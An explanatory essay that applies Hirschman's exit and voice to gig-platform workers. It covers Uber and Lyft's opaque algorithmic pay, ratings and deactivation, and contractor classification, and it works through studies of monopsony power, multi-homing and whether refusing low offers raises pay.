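# Exit, voice and regulation: what leverage workers and users have over algorithmic systems

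## What do exit and voice mean when an algorithm sets the terms?

Digital labour platforms are companies that use apps to sell rides, deliveries, cleaning or online piecework and to recruit the people who do the work. The International Labour Organization counted 777 of them in 2021, up from 142 in 2010, according to Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025), a study of seven platforms in the United States. Most of the 777 offer ride-hailing and delivery. On these platforms, software does much of what a supervisor would do elsewhere: it allocates work, sets pay, tracks performance and sometimes removes workers from the platform. Researchers call this algorithmic management.

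A worker who dislikes the terms can leave or try to change them. The economist Albert Hirschman named these responses exit and voice in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, and people still use those words when they debate the subject. He was writing about firms, schools and unions whose members could more or less see the decisions managers made, while a driver on a ride-hailing app sees much less of how decisions are made.

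### One trip from the driver's side

When an Uber driver in an American city receives an offer, the screen shows the fare, the destination, and the time and distance to the pickup point and then to the drop-off, according to Uber's *Upfront Fares, explained*. It does not show what the passenger pays, so the driver cannot work out from the offer Uber's take rate, the share of the passenger's payment that it keeps. The driver also does not learn why they received the offer. Uber states in its privacy notice that it matches drivers with riders partly on how likely the driver is to accept, based on past behaviour.

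Drivers can have very little time to decide whether to accept a trip. In 2022 Uber introduced Trip Radar, which shows one trip to several drivers at once and gives it to whoever accepts first. In The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022), a driver said he usually had a second or two to look and tap, too little to take in the details. That also leaves little time to weigh the cost of fuel and the empty drive back. The second or two is one driver's estimate about one feature, and ordinary requests may well stay on the screen longer.

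The fare is the hardest thing to interpret. Uber used to pay fixed rates per mile and minute, with a multiplier at busy times, so drivers could calculate the payment themselves. Since 2022 it has moved drivers to algorithmic pay, in which software sets the fare for each trip. Uber lists the inputs in broad groups: the trip's estimated length and duration, current demand at both ends, the odds of another trip soon afterwards, and historical earnings in the area. It does not publish the weights, and it declined to give Human Rights Watch the full list of factors. Uber says in *All new upfront fares* that it no longer posts the old rates because drivers now see the fare on every request before they accept.

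Seeing an offer for each trip helps a driver decide whether to take it. It does not help anyone work out whether pay has fallen since last month, because there is no longer a rate to compare. Uber promises that "every offer you get is just as good as the ones you miss", but drivers can't check this because they never see the offers that went elsewhere.

Researchers at Columbia University, quoted by Human Rights Watch, worry that such a system could learn each worker's reservation wage, the lowest pay they will accept for a job, and set its offers accordingly. An Uber driver in Cleveland described the same fear in an interview. Neither account shows that this happens, and the historical data on Uber's list concern areas and times of day, not individual drivers. But a driver cannot rule it out by looking at single offers.

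After the trip, the receipt shows the accepted fare and gives a reason if the payment differs. The passenger then rates the driver. Human Rights Watch identified ratings as one influence on later offers, along with acceptance history and reward schemes that favour workers who hit targets. The clearest evidence of their effect comes from Shipt, a US grocery delivery company, which averages a shopper's last fifty ratings and sends the most lucrative orders to the shoppers with the highest averages. Elizabeth S., a shopper in Michigan, received two four-star ratings in September 2023 and said that she earned less than $150 the next Sunday instead of her usual $200. If her other forty-eight ratings were all fives, her average would still have been 4.96. Shipt turned down her appeal against one of the two. The ratings may have caused the drop, or it may have been a slow Sunday, and a shopper can't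 tell which from the app.

The worst outcome is deactivation, in which a worker loses their account and with it access to the work. Of 127 platform workers whom Human Rights Watch surveyed in Texas in 2023, 40 had lost an account at least once, temporarily or for good. Nearly half of those 40 said the platform eventually cleared them, which Human Rights Watch takes as a sign of a high error rate. The sample was not random and could be biased in either direction. People with a grievance have more reason to answer, but those who never got their accounts back may have left platform work and been missed by the survey. The deactivated workers described the process more consistently. Most received no explanation or a poor one, and almost all struggled to understand how to appeal. Appeals generally go through the app, or by email to call-centre staff who have little authority to reverse a deactivation.

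### Hirschman's argument

Hirschman began with organisations in decline, such as a firm whose product gets worse, a union with poor leaders or a bad school. Economists had mostly studied the people who leave such organisations, while political scientists had mostly studied the people who complain. He wanted each discipline to consider the response the other studied. Milton Friedman had proposed school vouchers so that parents could express their views of a school by moving their child out of it. Hirschman remarked drily that the direct way for parents to express their views was to state them.

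When customers exit, sales fall, and managers look for the cause and, if the mechanism works, fix it. Exit is easy because customers don't have to explain themselves or cooperate with anyone, but falling sales don't show managers why they left. Exit also fails in some recognisable situations. Under a monopoly, customers have nowhere to go. If three carmakers all sell unsafe cars, unhappy buyers switch between them and no firm loses much. An organisation that doesn't depend on its customers' money may even welcome their departure. For example, the officials who run a public school might find their jobs easier once the most demanding parents have moved their children to private schools.

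People who use voice can say why they are dissatisfied. But voice takes time, usually needs many people at once, and works only if those who hear it have some reason to act. Hirschman thought voice was most likely to develop where people cannot leave, because they have no other outlet for their discontent. He feared that easy exit would weaken it, a claim he later softened. Loyalty, the third term in his title, is an attachment that keeps people in an organisation when they could leave, which gives complaints time to work. He thought members grow more attached to an organisation when they have influence over it, or believe they do. The political theorist Brian Barry objected that loyalty could be used to explain almost any outcome. He also pointed out that leaving and speaking are separate choices, since a person can complain while leaving, or stay and keep quiet.

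The US ride-hailing market resembles that of the carmakers. Uber had 76 per cent of sales in early 2024, and Lyft, the only other large company, had most of the rest. Lyft began moving to its own version of upfront pay in 2022, so a driver who switches companies moves from one opaque fare system to another. Most unhappy drivers keep both apps open and shift hours between them instead of leaving outright. Economists call this multi-homing, and it amounts to a partial exit. How far it protects them depends on the platforms' monopsony power, meaning their power to underpay drivers who cannot easily go elsewhere.

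Exit also sends a different signal on a platform. A driver who declines an offer exits for one trip. In Hirschman's firm, a lost sale prompts a manager to ask what went wrong, but on a platform a declined trip also becomes data about what the driver will accept, which the software can use to choose the next offer. In *Effective Voice*, Frey and Schneider (2020) describe a similar effect on social media, where a user who leaves one online community in anger may leave the company that hosts it better off, because the departure sharpens the user profile it sells to advertisers.

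Platforms also pay for loyalty. A San Francisco driver showed Human Rights Watch a menu of Uber bonuses called Quests, which offered $150 for 50 trips in four days, $205 for 60 and $270 for 70. A driver on trip 45 who switches to Lyft for the evening risks losing $150. Like loyalty in Hirschman's account, the bonuses keep drivers from leaving, but they are closer to an exit fee because they give them no influence and no particular reason to speak up.

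European evidence suggests that the kind of work affects which response people choose. *Exit, voice, and loyalty in the platform economy of Bologna city* (Frapporti and Pirone, 2023) draws on 229 interviews with people who worked through Uber, Deliveroo, Airbnb and the cleaning platform Helpling in seven cities. In Bologna, cleaners left Helpling and dealt directly with households to escape its commission, Deliveroo riders organised a union, and Airbnb hosts cooperated with the company. The evidence on cleaners is thin, since the project interviewed only two in Bologna, compared with twelve riders and fifteen hosts. The riders also fit Barry's objection rather well, since those who joined the protests said that they had changed platform more than once and would like to work for a delivery cooperative.

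### Being heard and being answered

Drivers can easily complain about a platform by writing to support, posting on forums or logging off together for a day, but none of this obliges anyone to act. Frey and Schneider distinguish affective voice, such as debate, which expresses a view and tries to move the people who hear it, from effective voice, such as a vote, which has a binding effect through a transparent process. They rank neither above the other, with good reason. Moderators on the discussion site Reddit once forced out its chief executive through concerted protest, without a vote, though a company that gives in to one protest has not agreed to give in to the next.

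They draw the boundary of effective voice a little loosely, allowing that a bureaucrat who drags his feet over an order may be exercising it, though foot-dragging is hardly a transparent process. For workers, it is more useful to read effective voice strictly, as a known procedure, such as a negotiated agreement or a ballot, whose result the company has to follow.

Accountability is the company's matching duty. A platform is accountable when it must explain its decisions to someone who can judge them and impose consequences. Uber's receipts only explain why a fare changed. A worker who appeals to a call centre can talk to someone, but that person cannot overrule the decision or penalise the company for making it.

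### What the contractor label removes

Much of this depends on how the law classifies workers. Most platforms engage drivers as independent contractors, whom the law treats as running their own businesses. Under federal law and most state law in the United States, contractors have no right to a minimum wage, overtime pay, unemployment insurance, compensation for injuries at work or paid sick leave. They also lack the federal right to form a union and bargain, so the classification weakens their voice as well as their pay. It also removes evidence, because federal law requires records of wages, hours and injuries only for employees.

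American law has no single test for who counts as an employee. Union rights depend on how far the company controls the way the work is done. Coverage by the federal minimum wage depends on whether the worker has the freedom and skill of a real entrepreneur. For unemployment insurance, many states use the "ABC test", which presumes employment unless the company shows that the worker is free of its control, does work outside its usual business and has an independent trade. The same driver can be an employee under one test and a contractor under another. Thirty states have passed laws that presume ride-hailing drivers to be contractors or designate them as such.

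Human Rights Watch argues that the contractor label is false because real contractors negotiate their price, while these companies dictate it to drivers. The platforms answer that drivers choose their own hours, and in a 2021 Pew Research Center survey, 49 per cent of current or recent platform workers called control over their schedule a major reason for taking the work.

European countries each define self-employment in their own laws, but self-employed workers generally have no right to the minimum wage, paid holiday, limits on working time or protection against dismissal. Britain has an intermediate category, and its Supreme Court placed Uber drivers in it in 2021, which gave them the minimum wage and paid holiday but not full employee rights. A 2024 European Union directive requires member states to presume employment where the facts point to control by the platform. Data rights in Europe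 do not depend on employment status, and drivers in the Netherlands have used them to sue Uber and its rival Ola for information about how the companies use their data.

In June 2026 the ILO adopted a treaty, Convention 193, that divides protections along similar lines. It entitles platform workers to freedom of association, collective bargaining, protection from discrimination and a safe workplace, whatever their employment status, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). They may also request a written explanation and a review, with human involvement, of an automated decision that cuts off their pay or their account. Governments must set a minimum wage for employees but need only consider one for other platform workers. The treaty passed by 406 votes to 8, with the United States opposed and Britain abstaining, and it binds only countries that ratify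 it.

### Three tests

Since so much is out of sight, a publicized strike or a new rival app in town proves little about whether workers gained anything. A useful first question is whether the terms changed, meaning pay, how work is shared out or the grounds for removal. A meeting with management or a promise to listen does not count as a change in terms.

It also matters whether the change was binding. In 2019 Instacart, a grocery delivery company, set minimum pay of $7 to $10 for each batch of orders. In July 2023 it announced a minimum of $4, which it could do because it had set the higher minimum itself.

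Finally, a platform may be able to offset a change in one term by changing another. DoorDash, the largest US food delivery company, lets its couriers choose a fixed hourly rate, but pays it only for the time between accepting an order and dropping it off. Couriers who choose this option may decline only one offer an hour. Their earnings therefore depend on utilisation, the share of logged-in time spent on paid tasks. At a rate of, say, $16, a courier who spends half the evening waiting makes $8 an hour before tips and petrol, even though the rate is unchanged.

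## Does being able to switch to a rival app protect workers?

A driver who keeps both Uber and Lyft open can move tomorrow's hours to whichever company pays better. Drivers who use only Uber may gain too, since Uber has a reason to pay everyone more if it expects enough drivers to switch. Economists measure how strongly drivers respond to a company's pay with the labour supply elasticity, the percentage by which the hours offered to the company change when its pay changes by one per cent. If Uber cuts pay by one per cent and drivers offer it four per cent fewer hours, the elasticity is 4.

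Some of those lost hours go to Lyft, and others disappear because drivers stay at home or newcomers never sign up. In their research review *Monopsony Makes it Big*, Caldwell, Dube and Naidu (2026) separate hours that move between employers from hours that workers withdraw altogether. They note that each extra employer a worker considers tends to raise the elasticity. But they don't treat the number of employers as a measure of power, because a company in a crowded market can still underpay people who know little about the other jobs or don't much like them.

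### From elasticity to pay

Suppose an hour of driving is worth *v* to a platform after its other costs, and the platform pays every driver the same hourly wage *w*. Drivers supply H(*w*) hours, so profit is (*v* − *w*) × H(*w*). A small rise in the wage attracts H′(*w*) extra hours, each of which earns the platform *v* − *w*. It also adds to the bill for all the hours that drivers would have worked anyway. Profit is highest where the gain equals the cost:

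(*v* − *w*) × H′(*w*) = H(*w*)

The elasticity *e* equals *w* × H′(*w*) / H(*w*). Substituting it gives (*v* − *w*) × *e* = *w*, and therefore:

*w* = *v* × *e* / (1 + *e*)

The markdown is the shortfall in pay as a share of what the hour is worth, and it equals 1 / (1 + *e*), where *e* is the elasticity. If an hour is worth $30 and the elasticity is 1, the platform pays $15, a markdown of 50 per cent. At an elasticity of 4 it pays $24 (20 per cent), and at 20 it pays $28.57 (just under 5 per cent). Raising the elasticity from 1 to 4 adds $9 an hour to the driver's pay, and raising it from 4 to 20 adds about half that, so workers can get a good deal of protection even if some of them would not leave at the first pay cut.

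Caldwell and colleagues report that most estimates, across many kinds of employer, lie between 1 and 4, with a median of about 2. They also distinguish having this power from using it, since a company may pay more than the formula predicts if it faces a minimum wage or worries that underpaid staff will do worse work. The formula also assumes that everyone gets the same wage, which would not be true under personalised pay.

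### Uber drivers with and without Lyft

In *Monopsony and the Gender Wage Gap*, Caldwell and Oehlsen (2018) studied how a rival app affects drivers' response to pay by randomly varying what Uber drivers earned. In experiments in Boston in 2016 and Houston in 2017, they offered drivers a week without Uber's fee, which raised hourly earnings by 25 to 39 per cent, depending on the fee each driver normally paid. Half the drivers got the offer in one week and half in the next, so each group served as a comparison for the other. About 60 per cent accepted, and the estimates account for those who did not. Uber supplied the data, and Oehlsen had worked there.

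Some of these drivers could not work for Lyft. It did not operate in Houston during the first round there, and in Boston it refused cars older than model year 2004, while Uber accepted cars from 2001. When pay rose 10 per cent, drivers with access to Lyft worked about 13 per cent more hours for Uber (an elasticity of 1.28), while those without access worked about 8 per cent more (0.84). The gap was widest among drivers aged 35 or under (1.39 with access and 0.53 without), perhaps because they find it easier to run two apps. Access to Lyft made about the same difference for men and women.

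The gap is less secure than those figures suggest. Caldwell and Oehlsen left a second Houston round out of their main analysis because of problems in carrying it out. When they include it, the elasticity for drivers with access to Lyft drops to 0.95, and the gap could be chance. They describe their results as insensitive to this choice, which overstates how stable the results are. They also studied about a million bonus offers that Uber made in one large city in late 2017. Again, drivers who could use Lyft responded more, with an elasticity of 1.37 against 1.08 among men and 1.18 against 0.82 among women. But only about 700 drivers there had cars too old for Lyft, and in the economists' preferred analysis, chance could again explain the gap.

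In the latest version of *Outside Options and Labor Supply*, Caldwell and Oehlsen (2026) estimate that access to one competing platform nearly doubles the elasticity of drivers' labour supply and cuts the implied markdown on their pay from 68 per cent to about 50 per cent. A rival app therefore helps drivers quite a lot, but they would still get only about half of what their work is worth.

That second figure is hard to believe as a description of what Uber paid. At the time, Uber kept roughly a third of what passengers paid, and costs such as insurance took about half of that, which leaves too little room for a 50 per cent markdown. The most likely explanation is that drivers had too little time to respond. A one-week offer may persuade a driver to work an extra evening, but few people would sign up to a new app or give up another job unless the offer lasted for months. The experiments are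 better evidence of the difference a rival makes than of how much drivers were underpaid.

### The fare, the share and the empty minutes

To estimate the level, Fisher (2025), in *Monopsony Power in the Gig Economy*, models what a driver earns in an hour as the product of three things:

hourly pay = price × driver's share × utilisation

For Uber in the United States around 2017, Fisher puts the price passengers pay for an hour of rides at $43.59, the driver's share after the take rate at 66 per cent, and utilisation, counting only time with a passenger in the car, at 51 per cent. Multiplying these gives the driver a little under $15 an hour.

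If Uber raises fares, some passengers stop booking and drivers wait longer between trips. If drivers' hourly pay rises, more of them log in, which also lengthens the time between trips. Passengers want cars to arrive quickly, so Uber has a reason not to cut drivers' pay so far that cars become scarce.

Fisher infers the elasticity from Uber's fares and take rate, without observing drivers leave. He assumes that Uber sets both to make the most profit. With costs at 18 per cent of the fare and strong competition for passengers, drivers would keep about 81 per cent of what passengers pay if Uber also had to compete hard for drivers. They kept 66 per cent. Under the markdown formula, the ratio of these two shares corresponds to an elasticity of 4.27 and a markdown of about a fifth. After allowing for changes in fares and waiting time, he estimates that Uber's power over drivers lowered their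 earnings by 15 per cent.

Fisher's elasticity estimate depends heavily on the take rate and Uber's costs, ranging from 2.4 to 11.6 across the nine combinations he tries. The data also come from a period when Uber charged drivers a fixed percentage, before it introduced algorithmic pay. Fisher suggests that the current take rate may be closer to 39 per cent than to the 34 per cent in his main estimate. With the same costs, the elasticity would then be 2.9, so drivers today may have less protection than his main estimate implies.

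He favours a commission cap, a legal limit on the share of each fare that a platform can keep. Many American cities and states instead set minimum pay for the time drivers spend with passengers. A platform can meet such a minimum by raising fares and keeping much the same share for itself. Because passengers can take a bus, drive or walk instead, demand falls sharply when fares rise, and drivers can lose more from time spent without passengers than they gain per trip. Under a cap the platform still raises fares, but drivers keep a larger share of them.

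Fisher estimates that a cap 15 percentage points below Uber's take rate would raise drivers' hourly pay by 14 per cent, or about $2, and lead Uber to raise fares by almost half. He says utilisation would fall by two-thirds, but with drivers' share of fares up by 23 per cent, that would cut hourly pay by about 40 per cent (1.23 × 1.5 × 0.33 ≈ 0.6). His elasticities imply a fall in utilisation of a little under 40 per cent, which does produce the 14 per cent gain. A simple model may be less reliable for such a large fare rise, though this one came close to predicting what happened to hourly pay after Seattle set minimum rates in 2021. Across his nine combinations, the gain from a cap ranges from 2 to 34 per cent.

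A cap would also need a careful definition. In 2017 Uber deducted about 25 per cent from the driver's fare and charged the passenger a separate booking fee. Fisher counts both and so reaches 34 per cent. A law that capped only the deduction would leave Uber free to raise the booking fee.

More competition could in principle raise pay as much as a cap would. But Fisher calculates that Uber's elasticity would have to almost triple for that to happen, and one more company of Lyft's size seems unlikely to increase it that much.

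### When Lyft offered better terms

In February 2024 Lyft promised drivers at least 70 per cent of what their riders paid each week, after external fees, and began showing them how each fare was divided. It started in its major markets and extended the promise nationwide three months later. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (Li, Liu and Sundararajan, 2026) used the delay to compare drivers in Los Angeles with drivers in two neighbouring markets, across 47 million rides. Weekly hours driven for Lyft rose by between 8.6 and 33.3 per cent, depending on the method. Drivers also completed more trips per hour and earned more per hour and per trip.

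Their preliminary results suggest that drivers who also worked for other platforms responded most, as one would expect if many of the extra hours came from Uber. The change is therefore fair evidence that drivers notice better terms and move towards them. However, the data come from Lyft, so they can't show whether Uber improved its own terms in response. Lyft also chose the 70 per cent itself, and a weekly share sets no minimum for fares or for trips per hour. Li and colleagues think guarantees like this could replace minimum pay laws, but Lyft could cut its guarantee as Instacart cut its minimum.

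### A market where switching takes one click

On Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online piecework platform, companies and researchers (called requesters) post small tasks, such as labelling images, each with a stated reward. Workers can switch between requesters in seconds, so if the effort of switching were the only obstacle, being able to leave should protect them.

In *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2020) estimated how much a requester's reward affects the labour it attracts. For a large set of posted tasks, they used machine learning to predict each task's reward and how quickly workers would take it up, based on its other features. They then tested whether tasks that paid more than predicted also filled faster than predicted. They also reanalysed five experiments that set payments at random. Both methods gave an elasticity of around 0.1, meaning that a 10%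 higher reward attracts about 1% more labour.

At that level of responsiveness, a requester who halved the reward would lose only about 7 per cent of its labour. The formula gives a markdown of 91 per cent, which is better read as a sign of how little requesters could pay than as a measure of what they withhold, since nothing obliges them to push rewards that low. Workers probably respond so weakly because they see a long list of tasks and compare few of them closely. A worker who skips a badly paid task leaves that requester but stays on Amazon's website, so the platform's own terms are unaffected.

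Stanton and Thomas (2025), in *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms*, studied an online marketplace where freelancers bid for jobs, and found that the workers kept a substantial share of the value created. A freelancer who sees few applicants for similar jobs has a better chance of being hired elsewhere, and so less reason to bid low. Freelancers who set their own price can bid higher as soon as they have a good alternative, whereas requesters set the price on Mechanical Turk and ride-hailing drivers can only accept or decline.

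### What it costs to use a second app

A driver who wants to add Lyft must fill in forms, pass a background check and have the car approved. After that, running both apps takes constant attention. Many drivers leave both on and take whichever request comes first, which can raise their earnings substantially. In the first Houston experiment, drivers spent about 40 per cent of their time neither carrying a passenger nor on the way to collect one, so a driver who halved that idle time would earn a third more. Caldwell and Oehlsen found drivers on online forums discussing how much effort it takes to run both apps, and several companies sell software to make it easier. *Understanding multi-homing and switching by platform drivers* (Guo, Haupt and colleagues, 2023) models drivers choosing between two platforms. It estimates that both switching and running two apps impose sizeable costs, and that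 lowering those costs would noticeably change the platforms' market shares and drivers' welfare.

Ratings also make it harder to leave one app entirely for another. The ratings that win a Shipt shopper better orders don't transfer to Instacart. A shopper who switches may be just as careful as those already there but has to build a new record, probably on worse orders. Workers lose more by leaving when their old platform gives greater rewards for a long, good record.

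Loyalty schemes go further, since they can penalise a driver for moving a few rides to a rival. Quest bonuses do this with lump sums, and a platform could do it with its commission. In a hypothetical scheme, a driver who completes 345 rides this month pays 17 per cent commission on all of next month's rides, instead of 20 per cent. One driver does 350 rides a month at an average fare of $15. If she gives ten of them to a rival that offers better terms, she misses the threshold and pays 20 per cent next month.

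She finishes the month on 340 rides and misses the threshold, so next month she pays an extra 3 per cent on 350 rides. On fares of $5,250, that is $157.50, or $15.75 for each of the ten rides she gave the rival, which is more than the whole fare. Even if the rival charged no commission, she would gain at most $3 a ride, or $30 in total, and would still be $127.50 worse off. If she had given the rival only five rides, she would have lost nothing.

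| Rides given to the rival | Rides left this month | Commission next month | Cost next month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 350 | 17% | $0 |
| 5 | 345 | 17% | $0 |
| 6 | 344 | 20% | $157.50 |
| 10 | 340 | 20% | $157.50 |

A driver who falls below the threshold loses the same discount however many rides she moves to a rival app. The scheme is therefore hardest on drivers who would move only a few hours of work, which is how most of them use a second app. A driver who does 200 rides a month never reaches the discount, so she can move rides without penalty, and one who does 500 can move 155 and still keep it. The platform could set the threshold to affect the busy drivers a rival would most like to recruit.

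Drivers may not work out what a discount next month is worth to them, or may not care about next month. *Managing Multihoming Workers in the Gig Economy* (Allon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) combined the records of a New York ride-hailing company that paid guaranteed hourly rates with public data on its competitor's trips. Drivers gave heavy weight to what they could earn in the next hour or so and little to what came later. About two-thirds of them used both companies more often than not, and they switched most around the times when hourly rates were due to change. This suggests that a discount next month does less to keep drivers than the arithmetic implies, while steady pay or a bonus for an unbroken run of trips does more. In the paper's simulations, both of these reduced switching. Making it harder to log off could lead drivers to leave for the competitor earlier in the day.

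### Two apps, one large market

Using several apps is now common. Lyft (2025) reported that 67 per cent of its drivers in Philadelphia also worked on other app-based platforms, and that 78 per cent drove for fewer than 20 hours a week. Nationally, about 39 per cent of gig workers did two or more types of gig job in 2021, up from 14 per cent in 2016, according to a survey that Allon and colleagues cite.

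The companies drivers switch between are very unequal in size, though, and passengers do little to narrow the gap. Jeffrey Fossett, Michael Luca and Yejia Xu compared Uber and Lyft prices for 2,238 matched trips in New York in one week of February 2025. *Do Rideshare Users Comparison Shop?*, a 2026 digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that riders there check both apps only 16 per cent of the time. If most riders open Uber out of habit, a driver who moves to Lyft for a better rate may wait longer between trips. If Lyft paid 5 per cent more per trip but kept the driver busy for 45 minutes of each hour instead of 50, hourly pay would fall by about 5 per cent. A smaller company that keeps drivers less busy has to pay noticeably more per trip to match the larger one's hourly pay.

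Uber and Lyft do not appear to have been competing for drivers by taking smaller fees. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, average platform fees per trip rose by 14 per cent to $5.30 at Uber and by 26 per cent to $3.11 at Lyft, according to *Inside the Q2 2026 rideshare economy* (2026) by Gridwise, a company that sells analytics to drivers. Median fares rose by 10 per cent at Uber and 7 per cent at Lyft. More premium rides probably explain some of the increase. Drivers' average gross pay per trip also reached a record $15.78 in cash terms, but fees grew faster than fares at both companies, and faster at Lyft, the smaller company, which has more need to attract drivers.

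Widespread switching can even worsen workers' terms. *A Theory of Multihoming in Rideshare Competition* (Bryan and Gans, 2019) models companies that pay some drivers to wait so that passengers get a car sooner. If drivers and passengers both use two apps, a driver paid by one company to wait may pick up the other's passenger. Each company then has less reason to pay for waiting, and in the model that pay falls to zero. The result is theoretical and leaves open whether drivers are worse off overall.

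### What flexible work is worth

Many drivers would object that all this leaves out the flexibility that draws them to the job. *The Value of Flexible Work* (Chen, Chevalier and colleagues, 2017) used hourly records of when Uber drivers worked, and at what pay, to estimate the lowest wage each would accept at different times. A parent may want $40 an hour to drive at school pick-up time but accept $12 afterwards. A driver's surplus is the gap between actual earnings and that minimum. The paper found that drivers got more than twice the surplus they would get from less flexible arrangements, and that they would cut their hours by more than two-thirds if they had to work fixed hours at the same pay. Oehlsen also worked on this study.

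This is good evidence that most drivers are better off with the work than without it, but a driver can gain a lot from Uber and still earn 15 per cent less than under full competition. The flexibility also helps explain why the markdown is possible. Fisher notes that passengers have many alternatives to ride-hailing, while drivers have few other jobs that let them start and stop at will. Someone who fits work around caring for a sick relative can't easily respond to a pay cut by moving to warehouse shifts.

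### When others can take the vacant place

Drivers who leave an app in protest make room for others, since almost anyone with a suitable car can join. Suppose passengers in a city need 500 hours of driving a day and drivers log in for 1,000, so utilisation is 50 per cent. Drivers who supply 100 of those hours then quit in protest at deactivations. The rest now carry passengers for 56 per cent of their time, and their hourly pay rises by 11 per cent without any change in rates. The higher pay attracts more hours, both from them and from newcomers. If the elasticity of hours with respect to hourly pay is 4, meaning that a 1 per cent rise in pay attracts about 4 per cent more hours, total hours settle at about 979, with hourly pay up by only 2 per cent. If the elasticity is 1, they settle at about 949, with pay up by 5 per cent.

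This calculation ignores passengers' reaction to longer waits, but it shows a limit to exit in these markets. When elasticity is high, a platform that cuts pay loses hours quickly, and it also regains hours quickly when people leave for other reasons. Switching can therefore deter pay cuts while doing very little about unfair deactivations or unexplained ratings, unless newcomers know about these problems and stay away too.

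Free entry also reduces pay gains. When a platform raises its rates, more drivers log in, and some of the increase is lost because each driver waits longer for trips. Fisher accounts for this in his model, so he looks at hourly pay instead of pay per trip.

New workers seem to keep joining gig apps. Apptopia (2026), a seller of app data, tracked six of these apps in the second quarter of 2026 and found that users aged 17 to 25 were the fastest-growing group on four. Their numbers rose by 70 per cent over a year on Lyft's driver app and by 27 per cent on Uber's. The growth is from a small base, since most users of these apps are over 35, and downloads do not show how many hours anyone works. New York has limited the number of ride-hailing drivers, partly to protect their earnings. Such a limit makes drivers who leave harder to replace, but it also shuts out people who want the work.

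## Does turning down low offers raise pay?

Declining a trip is the smallest form of exit, and the driver loses only the fare and perhaps a few minutes of waiting. Drivers who decline low offers hope that the platform will either treat them as hard to please and send them better offers later, or raise the pay for the refused job until somebody takes it. If the platform only raises the pay for that job, the next driver benefits, and the one who refused gains nothing unless others refuse jobs too.

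### From a rate card to a price for each trip

Under Uber's old rates per mile and minute, turning down trips had little effect on a driver's next fare. Upfront Fares gave every trip its own price. Sam Vance, a full-time driver in Columbus, Ohio, told The Markup that he used to average about $1 a mile. Under the new system he got $14 for a 20.9-mile trip and $6 for an 8.8-mile trip. Uber replied that the two trips were not necessarily representative, that drivers would earn less on long trips and more on short ones, and that it had seen no effect on earnings in cities that had used the system for more than six months. Vance chose the examples himself, so they can't show whether the system lowered pay overall, though his shorter trip also paid less than before.

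A company that sets a new price for every trip can in principle set a different one for every driver. In *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*, the law professor Veena Dubal (2023) argues that Uber and similar companies do this. She defines algorithmic wage discrimination as paying individual workers different hourly wages for broadly similar work, using formulas that keep changing and draw on detailed data about location, behaviour, supply and demand. The definition includes how the software assigns jobs, since a driver with no trips earns nothing. Dubal compares paying each worker as little as they will accept to price discrimination, in which a shop charges each customer as much as they will pay.

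Her evidence comes from more than eight years among Uber and Lyft drivers organising in and around San Francisco. One told her that drivers in the same area saw different surge bonuses at the same moment, perhaps 10 for one and 8 for another. Another, Domingo, had done 95 of the 96 rides he needed for a $100 bonus, then waited 45 minutes in a popular area at ten at night for the last one. He suspected that the app was passing him over for drivers further from their bonus, but admitted that he could not verify it.

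Dubal's definition is wide enough to cover two drivers who are paid differently because demand differs between their parts of town, even if the software uses nothing about their habits. Her fieldwork is good evidence that pay varies between drivers in ways they cannot predict, but it can't show that the software estimates the lowest pay a driver would accept, and she says only that it may. Her objection doesn't depend on such estimates, because she holds that people who do the same work should earn similar amounts and know roughly what to expect. She therefore wants a ban that workers cannot sign away. She also thinks the variation makes drivers harder to organise, because those who earn less wonder what they are doing wrong.

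### What a refusal reveals

Suppose a platform offers a driver $8 for a short trip, and her reservation wage, the least she would accept, is $7. If she accepts, the platform will offer her $8 for the same trip tomorrow. If she refuses, it will offer her $10. Accepting on both days earns her $2 in total above her minimum. Refusing today and accepting tomorrow earns her $3 above it, so she does better to refuse today's offer even though it exceeds her minimum.

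Refusing costs her the difference between $8 and her minimum, *m*. In return she gets $2 more on each of the next *n* trips, with some probability *p* that the platform raises its offers at all. Refusing pays if

2 × *n* × *p* > 8 − *m*

With one certain trip to come, that is true for any driver whose minimum is above $6. A driver who would have done the trip for $4 gives up $4 by refusing, and if the chance of a better offer is only one in two, she needs at least five more trips at the higher price to come out ahead. She also has to be willing to wait. Allon and colleagues found that New York drivers gave little weight to earnings more than an hour or so away, which suggests that many would take the $8. If refusing also brings fewer offers, the lost trips can cancel the gain, as a single missed $8 trip would for the driver with a $7 minimum.

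The platform raises its offer only because a refusal suggests a high minimum. Say half its drivers have a minimum of $7 and the other half $9. If they all accept any offer that meets their minimum, everyone who accepts $8 is a $7 driver, and the platform never needs to pay them more. If the $7 drivers refuse $8 as well, the platform learns nothing from a refusal and has to make everyone the same offer the next day. When the trip is worth $13 to the platform after its other costs, an offer of $10, which everyone accepts, earns it $3 every time. An offer of $8 earns it $5, but only from the half who accept, or $2.50 on average, so it offers $10. When the trip is worth $11, the two offers earn it an average of $1 and $1.50, so it stays at $8. Bluffing therefore works on the platform's most profitable trips, and an Uber driver can't identify those because the offer doesn't show what the passenger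 pays.

### Did choosy drivers do better?

In *Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*, Jyotsana Kala, a doctoral economist at the University of California, Irvine, uses data on Uber drivers in the United States to test whether pay responds to refusals. Uber switched markets to algorithmic pay at different times, so Kala compares the change in drivers' pay in markets that had switched with the change over the same period in markets that had not yet switched. If pay per trip fell by, say, $1.50 in the switched markets and 20 cents in the others, the estimated effect of the switch would be a drop of $1.30. This assumes that pay would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the switch.

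Kala finds that the switch significantly lowered average earnings per trip and widened the differences between drivers. It also shortened the wait between trips and lowered passengers' fares. Hourly pay may not have fallen, since a driver who earns $11 instead of $12 for a 20-minute trip earns the same per hour if the wait for the next one drops from ten minutes to seven and a half. In Britain, by contrast, drivers' waiting time rose after Uber's change, according to an Oxford audit that Sharp summarises for the Trades Union Congress in *The human price of dynamic pay*.

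Earnings per trip fell most for the drivers who rejected the fewest offers. Kala thinks this is because Uber's software estimates drivers' reservation wages from the offers they accept and reject, then adjusts their offers to match. But Upfront Fares also let choosy drivers pick out the better trips, so their pay would have fallen less even if everyone nearby saw the same offers. Distinguishing between these explanations requires data on the fares drivers refused as well as the ones they accepted.

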